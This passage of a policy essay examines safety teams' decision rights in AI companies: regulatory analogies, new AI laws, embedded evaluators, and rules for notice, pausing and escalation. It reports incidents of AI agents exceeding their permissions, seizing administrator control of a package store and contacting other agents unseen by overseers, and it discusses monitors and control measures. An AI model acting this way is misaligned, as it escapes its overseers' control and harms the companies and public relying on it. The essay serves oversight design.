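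Conflicts of interest have led to fines. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. In 2022 the Berlin authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a retail group's subsidiary whose officer was also managing director of two companies that processed data for it. He was supposed to check decisions he had made himself. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, that a conflict can exist if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data.

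A similar test would be useful in AI companies. The person who decides what a model will learn and how to train it should not also be its independent assessor. Amelia Glaese's combined research and safety post at OpenAI might fail this test, depending on which research decisions she makes.

Protection from dismissal is limited because an employer can give a different reason for dismissing someone. The German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer in a reorganisation, saying it was outsourcing her work. German law lets employers dismiss these officers only for a serious reason, which is stronger protection than the EU regulation gives. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that a country may add such protection as long as it does not undermine the regulation's aims. A rule against retaliation would likewise do little for a safety team after a reorganisation like OpenAI's in July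 2026 if the employer said it had only changed its structure.

An AI company could copy most of Article 38 of the GDPR into its own policy, but its safety staff would still lack the backing of a regulator, who can fine an organisation for failing to involve its data protection officer. Data protection officers can also cite an established body of law, including years of decisions about what counts as personal data or valid consent. AI safety staff often have to argue about the standard and the evidence at the same time.

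### The Qualified Person's signature

EU medicines law goes further. A 2001 directive requires every medicines manufacturer to have the continuous services of at least one Qualified Person, who needs a relevant degree and practical experience. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the manufacturer has made and checked it in line with the law and the medicine's official authorisation. The chief executive cannot sign instead unless she is also a Qualified Person.

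This comes close to a veto over each batch. The manufacturer could look for a more willing Qualified Person, but it must tell the regulator in advance of a planned replacement, and immediately if the replacement is unexpected. The Qualified Person also risks suspension while under investigation for neglecting their duties, which national authorities must enforce.

The signature can still become a formality. A Qualified Person cannot watch every step of production and relies on records from colleagues and suppliers. One who signs hundreds of batches a year may have little real authority over most of them. The rules also leave room for judgement, as European guidance allows the Qualified Person to certify a batch after an unexpected departure from the approved process if the batch still meets its specification and an assessment finds no significant effect on quality, safety or efficacy.

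The main obstacle to giving an AI safety team the same power is that the team has no approved specification to compare a new model with. A Qualified Person checks that a new batch of medicine matches what a regulator has already judged safe enough to sell, usually after years of trials. An AI safety team has to make the safety judgment itself, about a model whose abilities may surprise its makers.

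But part of a safety team's work resembles checking a batch. Somebody could certify that the company has finished the tests it promised, that the institute has had the model for two weeks, and that customers will get the same safeguards the team tested. In the fictional company, all three statements would have been false on 1 June. The product team's change to the filter on 31 May would have been enough to prevent the signature, without anyone needing to estimate the probability of a cyberattack.

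A company could make such a certificate binding and still leave the harder judgement about acceptable risk to its leaders. For that judgement, Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions about using models inside the company. They draw mainly on the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, because harm from these can also spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. A certificate would give the two bodies reliable facts, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept from a model that had passed every test.

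## What do laws and outside evaluators add?

European law requires employers to involve their data protection officers in time, though it gives the officers no veto. The main AI laws in the EU, California and New York give safety teams no such right to be involved. They mostly require a company to write down how it manages severe risks and to follow what it wrote. They therefore give some legal backing to a safety team that already has strong written rights, but add very little for a team that has none.

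### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Companies whose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect a whole society, have to assess and reduce them. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

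That chapter requires signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk at every level, from the board to the operational teams. Each company must decide who oversees the work, who manages each risk, who monitors those managers and who checks that the arrangement is adequate. It must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture", in which staff can challenge decisions and risk assessors are independent enough to assess risks honestly.

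The fictional company's April loan of computers would have been hard to reconcile with the duty on resources. The duty on information might have helped in March, because a safety team can hardly assess a model that engineers are using without its knowledge. But the code leaves the details to the company, which could allocate responsibility clearly by giving every decision to its chief executive. The code sets no deadline for an operational team to tell the safety team of its plans, and it gives the safety team no authority to halt them.

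The code is more exact about reporting incidents. A signatory must send the authorities a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline counts from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so the code does not solve the problem that arose at OpenAI in May 2026, when one team knew something that the people responsible for incidents did not.

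Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying it out, and how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses one extensively internally.

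SB 53 therefore gives legal force to the company's own rules. If the fictional company had promised in its framework to test every model before its own engineers used it, the March trial would have broken the law. If it had promised only to review "extensive" internal use, the same trial by a few engineers might have been legal. The head of the safety team could not have sued in either case, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under these provisions. But she could have told the chief executive that launching without successful tests would be illegal, which might have persuaded the company's lawyers to support her.

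The company can also change the framework. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days. The fictional company could have added "where practicable" on 30 May, launched on 1 June and published the amendment in late June. Because a company is liable for breaking its own rules, its lawyers also have a reason to keep those rules vague. Promising the safety team 48 hours' notice of every internal deployment creates a legal risk that promising "appropriate coordination" largely avoids.

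SB 53 also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. Anyone who writes public statements on these subjects now has a reason to check with the safety team that they are true. But the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. So a company that published a false assurance because nobody had told its press office about a bypass might escape a penalty, unless a court thought the failure to ask was unreasonable.

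The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes that in every 26 minutes or so, so the prospect of a public lawsuit probably matters more than the money. California's case against OpenAI is based on older laws.

Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition includes loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured, and a model deceiving its developer only if this happens outside tests designed to produce that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face may not have met this definition. A company that told staff to report only what the law requires would miss many of the early signs its safety team needs.

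New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline would put more pressure on internal reporting. If an engineer recorded a serious incident as a software bug on a Friday evening, most of the 72 hours could pass before anyone on the safety team came back to work.

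Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits. An auditor can compare a company's rules with its records and find a launch that lacked the required signature. That makes a bypass riskier for whoever arranges it, if it leaves a record. But an audit usually covers a period that has ended, and auditors can check compliance only with rules that exist. If company rules allowed the fictional chief executive to overrule the safety team on 1 June, an auditor would have to accept the decision.

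### Protection for staff who speak up

SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter.

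These protections suit a safety team member whom managers have overruled better than the engineer on duty, who may not count as someone responsible for catastrophic risk. The same could be true of whoever first saw OpenAI's agents using the message board in May. An older California law protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but an agent leaving notes for other agents does not look like a crime.

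The EU's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, which matters because outside firms do much of the industry's testing. But it covers only breaches of the law, and a person has to recognise a breach before reporting it.

Whistleblower laws therefore help most with deliberate concealment. If a manager orders a safety researcher to delete a bad test result, the researcher knows something is wrong and needs protection from the manager. In the fictional company's March trial, nobody was hiding anything, and the engineer had no reason to think he had anything to report.

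### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies will monitor their models during training and deployment, "empower an internal team" to make sure the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether it does, and designate an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

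The word "empower" comes closer to decision rights than anything in SB 53, but the accord lets each company decide what it means. The internal team is supposed to make sure that problems get fixed. It could hardly do this if it wasn't told about the problems or couldn't delay a release until they were fixed. But a chief executive could still claim to have empowered the team by giving it a budget and a monthly meeting.

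The board committee may be more useful. Under the accord, it must receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external auditors. If a company follows this literally, a safety team that runs some of those controls can reach the board without the chief executive's permission. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not give its Safety Advisory Group that ability. The accord sets no timetable for these reports, so a quarterly summary would satisfy it, and a disputed launch could go ahead before the committee met.

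Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that no government body chooses the auditors and that the companies have not agreed on a single testing method, though they have promised to meet and develop standards. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

| Rule | In force | Main duty inside the company | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | The Act's rules since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Allocate responsibility for systemic risk, with adequate resources | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
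| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Follow the published framework, describe compliance truthfully, provide a reporting channel | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Follow the published framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Empower an internal team, use an outside evaluator, designate a board committee | None |

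Federal law could remove some of these duties. The White House has proposed a policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to an unreviewed, machine-generated summary in the AI policy database AGORA (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing its protections for staff, safety researchers in California would have to rely on older, more general laws. Amodei has proposed federal legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. A legal requirement to admit evaluators would at least prevent a company from withdrawing their access after an unwelcome report.

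### METR's desks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to some of its staff, models and records. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before release and had little control over what the public learned. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it had the final say over which outside findings went into its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its post.

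Amodei promised on 12 September to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR published its own demands on 14 October, including private interviews with staff and openness about any limits on access.

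Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to a quotation in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but it says it will generally try to share them when a question really depends on them. The six also can't share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

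METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

Only METR has this much access. Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

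Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. The two arrangements also differ in size. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The August investigation at OpenAI gives this worry some support, because Wijk and colleagues had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

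### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. METR and Apollo Research were already testing its models. Transluce studies how to understand and oversee AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House accord.

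| Evaluator | People and time | Access to staff | Access to records | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; end date not established | Much like a colleague in risk assessment | Internal tools, with three categories excluded | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may criticise |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest others | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
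| METR at OpenAI | Not established | Not established | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | Selected models, alignment tests and safety case documents | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
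| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not established | Works with OpenAI's researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It is investigating whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them, and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

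The rule on conversations is stricter. Zvi reports that Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

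OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's assessment was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving Hugging Face as an example. Instead, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on a further agreement.

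### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", but critics say the November agreements fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

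Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's September post an "awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni wrote that during the week he left, he watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised it. He said nobody had a good answer. All three have a dispute with OpenAI, but their complaint matches the published terms.

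OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims under review.

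That may be true, but it does not answer the criticism, because an evaluator can have excellent material on one question and still have much less access than an employee. The lack of standards is also a weaker explanation than it might have been in September, because Anthropic had published broader terms with METR a month before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's better defence is that wider access carries practical risks. An intruder might steal the account of any outsider who can read internal messages, and four organisations would create more of this risk than one.

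The argument resumed in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how far apart they are. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

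Zvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For decision rights, this is the most important omission. An evaluator could conclude that a model was well behaved without learning that the team training it had skipped a required review. The second Transluce assessment may come closest to covering this, since OpenAI plans to tell Transluce how test results affect release decisions.

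### How an outsider can strengthen an objection

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and asked METR to review it. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, had also written an internal review, and METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of that review. An evaluator who can read such a review knows what the company's own sceptics think and can check whether management has answered them.

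Access of this kind makes an objection harder to ignore. Suppose an evaluator at the fictional company had read the safety team's memo of 1 June and had the same publication rights as METR at Anthropic. The chief executive could still have launched, but she would have known that the evaluator might soon report that she had done so before the tests were finished, and could criticise any attempt to redact the report. The head of the safety team would not have needed to leak anything or risk her job.

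Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI could more easily hide the same objection. If the head of the safety team mentioned it in conversation, Apollo could publish it only with OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence. A written record would help if it was among the records OpenAI had agreed to share. Apollo could announce that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers would not know whether it was a minor detail or a warning about a launch.

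The law gives employees little protection when they talk to embedded evaluators. SB 53 protects employees who report to recipients such as the attorney general and certain people inside the company, but not those who report to an embedded evaluator. Zvi writes that the ostensible reason for firing the three OpenAI researchers was that they improperly shared information during outside safety work. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. A company could reduce this fear by stating in writing that staff may discuss any safety concern with an embedded evaluator, except for a few listed subjects.

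An outside evaluator can also settle a technical dispute. Research managers may suspect that a safety team exaggerates dangers because finding them is its job. That suspicion is harder to maintain if an evaluator runs its own tests and gets the same result. The evaluator's report could then go to the board committee that the accord requires, reaching people with power over the chief executive sooner than a public report would.

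Outside evaluation can also weaken a safety team's position. A chief executive who wants to launch could cite a favourable report against her own safety team, even if the evaluator had examined only one training run. This is a good reason to let evaluators say publicly what they could not examine. It is also a reason for the safety team to read the report before management uses it.

### Outsiders who hear too late

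METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day that agents in OpenAI's research environment took administrator control of the company's package store. METR had access to the finished model, a version with fewer restrictions, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. None of this would have shown what agents were doing on OpenAI's network, and the people who answered the questionnaire could report only what they knew.

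Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. An embedded evaluator can examine both earlier development and these procedures, which an outsider with access only to the model cannot do.

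An evaluator who works in the company's office can still miss an incident that nobody reports. If the engineer on duty files it as a software bug, the evaluator has to find it among thousands of others. Six people cannot watch every training run at night. METR's agreement with Anthropic reportedly gives METR the right to publish, but not to stop a run.

People with no access usually find out even later. In late August 2026 Von Arx and another researcher, Cormac Slade Byrd, searched the open web for signs of unauthorised agents and found two months of activity on a public wiki. TNW reports that the incident dated from May and that OpenAI had known about it for weeks without announcing it. The two researchers made it public, but too late for anyone to use the discovery to prevent the attack in July.

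A whistleblower faces the same delay for a different reason. She has to notice the problem, decide it is serious, and usually try to persuade her managers before she risks going outside. An authority then has to understand her report and act on it. Even two weeks would have been too long for the fictional launch, where the safety team had the finished model for five days.

Evaluators need timely notice almost as much as the safety team does. If operational teams already have to tell the safety team before they connect a new model to internal tools, the company can copy the evaluator on the same message with almost no extra work. Without that notice, the evaluator may learn of the connection only by coming across it in the logs.

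## What should rules on notice, stopping and escalation say?

Laws such as California's SB 53 and the evaluators now working inside AI companies rely heavily on rules the companies write for themselves. The fictional company's rule about signing off launches applied only on 1 June, after colleagues had made most of the important decisions. Better rules would apply earlier and cover what happens when somebody forgets to send a message, disagrees with the reply or gets no reply.

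### Who owns the risk?

Giving a safety team more power can make everybody else less careful, as some researchers believe happened at banks that appointed risk officers. Many industries try to prevent this with the three lines of defence model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts to AI companies. The managers who develop and sell products form the first line and remain responsible for the risks. Specialists in risk, law and compliance form the second line, which advises and monitors those managers and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check everybody else's work and report to the board.

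Schuett would make research leads and product managers responsible for the risks of their own projects, preferably under a single senior executive, because sharing responsibility between executives can dilute it. In the fictional company, the head of product would then have to present the safety case for the June launch. The safety team would examine the case and accept or reject it, but would not write it. If the launch later caused harm, the head of product could not use the safety team's approval as an excuse.

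A safety team that can refuse launches does not fully fit this model. Schuett counts a legal team as part of the second line only if it advises and has no power to decide. By the same test, a safety team with a binding signature is partly a decision-maker, so someone else should check how it uses the signature, including whether it delays launches without good reason.

In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75 per cent said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that nobody is really in charge when several people share responsibility. They also warn that the specialists may not realise they see only what operational managers choose to show them. Assigning responsibility does not solve that problem, so a company also needs rules about notice.

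### What should trigger notice?

People should be able to tell whether they owe notice without judging how dangerous something is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", and an engineer could easily misjudge whether his is one of them. A plain event, such as somebody outside the training team getting access to a model, is easier to recognise. Plain triggers matter most for internal use, because people outside the company are unlikely to ask about a trial that an engineer forgets to report. Customers and journalists soon notice a public release, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment gives outsiders no such signals.

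The table suggests triggers for the fictional company. The times are illustrative.

| Event | When to give notice | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| The training team adds tasks that teach a dangerous skill on an agreed list, such as breaking into networks | Five working days before | The tasks and the expected improvement |
| Anyone outside the training team gets access to a model, or a model gets a new tool, password or network connection | Two working days before | The users, their purpose, the permissions and an end date |
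| Sales staff agree a launch date with a customer | Before they sign | The date, the model and any promised features |
| Anyone changes a safeguard that the safety team has begun to test | Before the change | The change and the reason for it |
| A model crosses a boundary, interferes with monitoring or contacts other agents without permission | Within an hour of anyone seeing it | What happened, where the logs are and whether it is still going on |
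| Anyone proposes to take staff or computers from the safety team | Five working days before | The amount, the dates and the tests it would delay |

The end date comes from a proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues for a register of AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a short statement of its purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it shuts down unless someone extends it. If the March trial had been limited to six engineers and two weeks, it could not have become permanent through neglect, because the connection would have closed automatically.

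Notice should go to whoever is on call, with a named deputy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 25 per cent for explaining its governance structure, because the company's framework described how it plans, evaluates and decides but gave too little detail on which bodies take part. A rule to "inform the safety team" would be similarly vague. Ten people might receive the message and each assume a colleague was dealing with it.

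There may also be too many messages to read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. At that rate, 5,000 flags from a single incident would take nearly two years to review, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. A company could treat most notices as records that need no reply, and give standing permission for routine steps such as a second trial with the same model, users and tools. But an employee who sees an agent cross a boundary should phone the person on call, so the warning does not join the queue of automatic flags.

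### A duty to report or a gate

Suppose the company makes 20 launches a year, and the responsible team reports each one with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that the safety team hears about all of them is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

In almost two years out of three, at least one launch would go ahead without the safety team's knowledge. To have a 90 per cent chance of reporting every launch in a year, teams would need to report each one with a probability of about 99.5 per cent, which is a lot to expect of busy people.

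The company could instead build a gate, meaning software that blocks a launch until the safety team has received notice. A team that forgets to give notice then finds out immediately and has every reason to give it. Even an imperfect gate helps a great deal. If it misses one unreported launch in ten, the chance that any given launch goes ahead without notice falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent. The chance that the safety team receives notice of all 20 launches in a year rises to 0.995^20, about 90 per cent.

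The assumption of independence also makes the duty to report look better than it is, because some teams will be worse at reporting than others. If 19 launches come from teams that always report and one comes from a team that never does, the average is still 95 per cent, but the year's reports can't be complete. Reminders might help a team that forgets, but a gate also works on a team that has decided not to report.

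The gate has to control something people need, such as the password that connects a model to other software. An online form would not have stopped the engineer in March, because he could change the settings himself. Stix and colleagues include this kind of control in their design for internal deployment. In that design, an Internal Deployment Team tests a model before other staff use it, sets up technical limits on access and sends a report to the Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. The board decides whether to allow the deployment and, if so, writes a policy on who may use the model and for what. It can later review how staff are using the model, audit their permissions or ask for an outside assessment.

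Stix and colleagues intend the design only for highly advanced systems, and they would prefer to staff the board with independent outside experts. Those experts could hardly meet for every trial by six engineers, so even for such systems the board would probably have to approve a general policy for small trials and let the team grant access under it.

The gate also needs an emergency override. If attackers are exploiting a faulty safeguard at three in the morning, an engineer should be able to install a repair at once. The software could let her through when she enters a reason, alert the safety specialist on call, and keep alerting managers until somebody has reviewed the change. Auditors should look at every use of the override, because a team that declared three emergencies a month would probably be avoiding the normal procedure.

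### When nobody answers

Treating silence as approval gives operational teams an incentive to ask when the safety team is unlikely to answer in time, such as late on a Friday, but treating it as refusal lets a slow or understaffed safety team hold up any project without giving a reason.

The default when the safety team doesn't reply in time could depend on whether the company can undo the step. A two-week trial by six engineers, with no internet connection, could start if the team had not replied within two working days, since the team could still disconnect the model later. A public release should wait for the team's reply. Once the deadline passed, the system would alert the head of the safety team and then the chief executive, which would put pressure on those who had failed to reply.

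The safety team's time limit should start only when the team has everything it needs. The fictional team received the finished model on 27 May, and its tests would take twelve days with the computers it had. Under this rule, its deadline would have been 8 June, regardless of what the sales staff had promised. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish in advance what they must complete, such as particular tests or the review of an incident, before each major step. They use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that a company carries from one stage into the next.

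Some disputes need the opposite default because inaction is the dangerous outcome, as it was when OpenAI's staff disagreed about calling the police. A reviewer's recommendation to call them could take effect after two hours unless a named manager rejected it in writing. This would lead to some mistaken referrals, so the company would need a careful standard for recommending one.

### Who may stop work, and for how long?

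OpenAI's incident of 20 September shows why staff should pause first and investigate afterwards. According to the company's account, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, monitoring software flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The reviewer may well have needed hours to understand what was happening, but the run could have been paused during that time.

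Anyone who works with a model should be able to pause a run or a trial for a few hours. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory, without fear of punishment. A false alarm would waste some computing time, but little enough that a company could trust many people with this right. The head of the safety team could extend the pause to three days, and a longer one would need the chief executive's approval.

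Each pause should have both a time limit and a condition for resuming. In August OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards. Without a condition, a pause can end before anyone has fixed the problem. The time limit keeps the pause from lasting indefinitely, because somebody has to decide on a known date whether staff have met the condition.

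A company that uses AI agents for research also has to decide what the agents may authorise. An agent could safely be allowed to pause work, but only a person should be able to resume it, approve a launch or weaken the monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions reserved for people. They note that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which ones.

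Human approval can become a formality too. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent was secretly promoting an option chose it 86 per cent of the time. They do not report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the figure does not show how much the agents influenced them. But someone who approves a restart should at least see the original evidence as well as an agent's summary.

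### What is a week of testing worth?

Suppose a launch has a 2 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of harm, and further testing would halve that chance. The expected harm falls from $40 million to $20 million, so the testing is worth $20 million. If each day of delay costs $3 million, the testing is worth doing as long as it takes less than

$20 million ÷ $3 million ≈ 6.7 days

This assumes that the company will act on what it finds. Testing averts nothing if the launch will go ahead whatever the results.

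A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may bear the cost of delay and none of the harm. The testing is then worth nothing to him, so even one day of it is too much. If he bore the full cost of delay and a tenth of the harm, he would accept about 16 hours of testing. He could reach both answers honestly while fully believing the safety team's figures.

The head of the safety team may have the opposite problem. If people blame her for every accident and never for lost revenue, she has reason to keep testing for months to remove a tiny risk. Someone accountable for both accidents and lost revenue should therefore make the final decision on a long delay. The chief executive comes closest, although she too may give little weight to harm to people outside the company.

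How quickly the tests produce results also matters. Suppose the first two days of testing reduce the chance of harm from 2 per cent to 1.3 per cent, and the next four reduce it to 1 per cent. The first two days cost $6 million and bring a benefit of $14 million, while the next four cost $12 million and bring a benefit of only $6 million. A six-day stop is just worth doing, but a two-day stop would be much better. This is a good reason to make stops short and require somebody to justify each extension with the latest results.

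The probabilities will usually be guesses, and people who want to launch can guess low. If the initial chance of harm were 0.5 per cent, the same halving would justify a delay of less than two days. Both sides should write down their estimates before they know how long a delay those estimates would justify. The calculation also leaves out any promise the company has made. The result might give the fictional company a reason to ask for more flexibility, but the company still could not count an unfinished test as a successful one.

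### Who may overrule the safety team?

Only the chief executive should be able to overrule the head of the safety team, and she should have to do it in writing before the work goes ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether the company could still reverse it and, later, what happened. A public summary would name anyone who had overridden a warning, but the names of those who gave the warning would stay confidential so that junior staff could object safely. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea, but a company could adopt it with a shared document and a deadline.

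The chief executive's reasons should respond to the objection as the safety team worded it. She might dispute the facts, or accept them and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The board can assess either answer. She should also hear from the specialists who ran the tests, since a head of safety can soften or withdraw an objection that the specialists still hold. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the practice of polling each station in turn before a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" holds the launch.

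An appeal to the board is useless if the launch goes ahead before the board decides. The fictional company could use these steps, again with illustrative times.

| Stage | Who decides | Time limit | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody raises a serious concern | The safety specialist on call and the owner of the work | Four hours | The work pauses |
| They disagree | The heads of the safety and operational teams | One day | The work stays paused |
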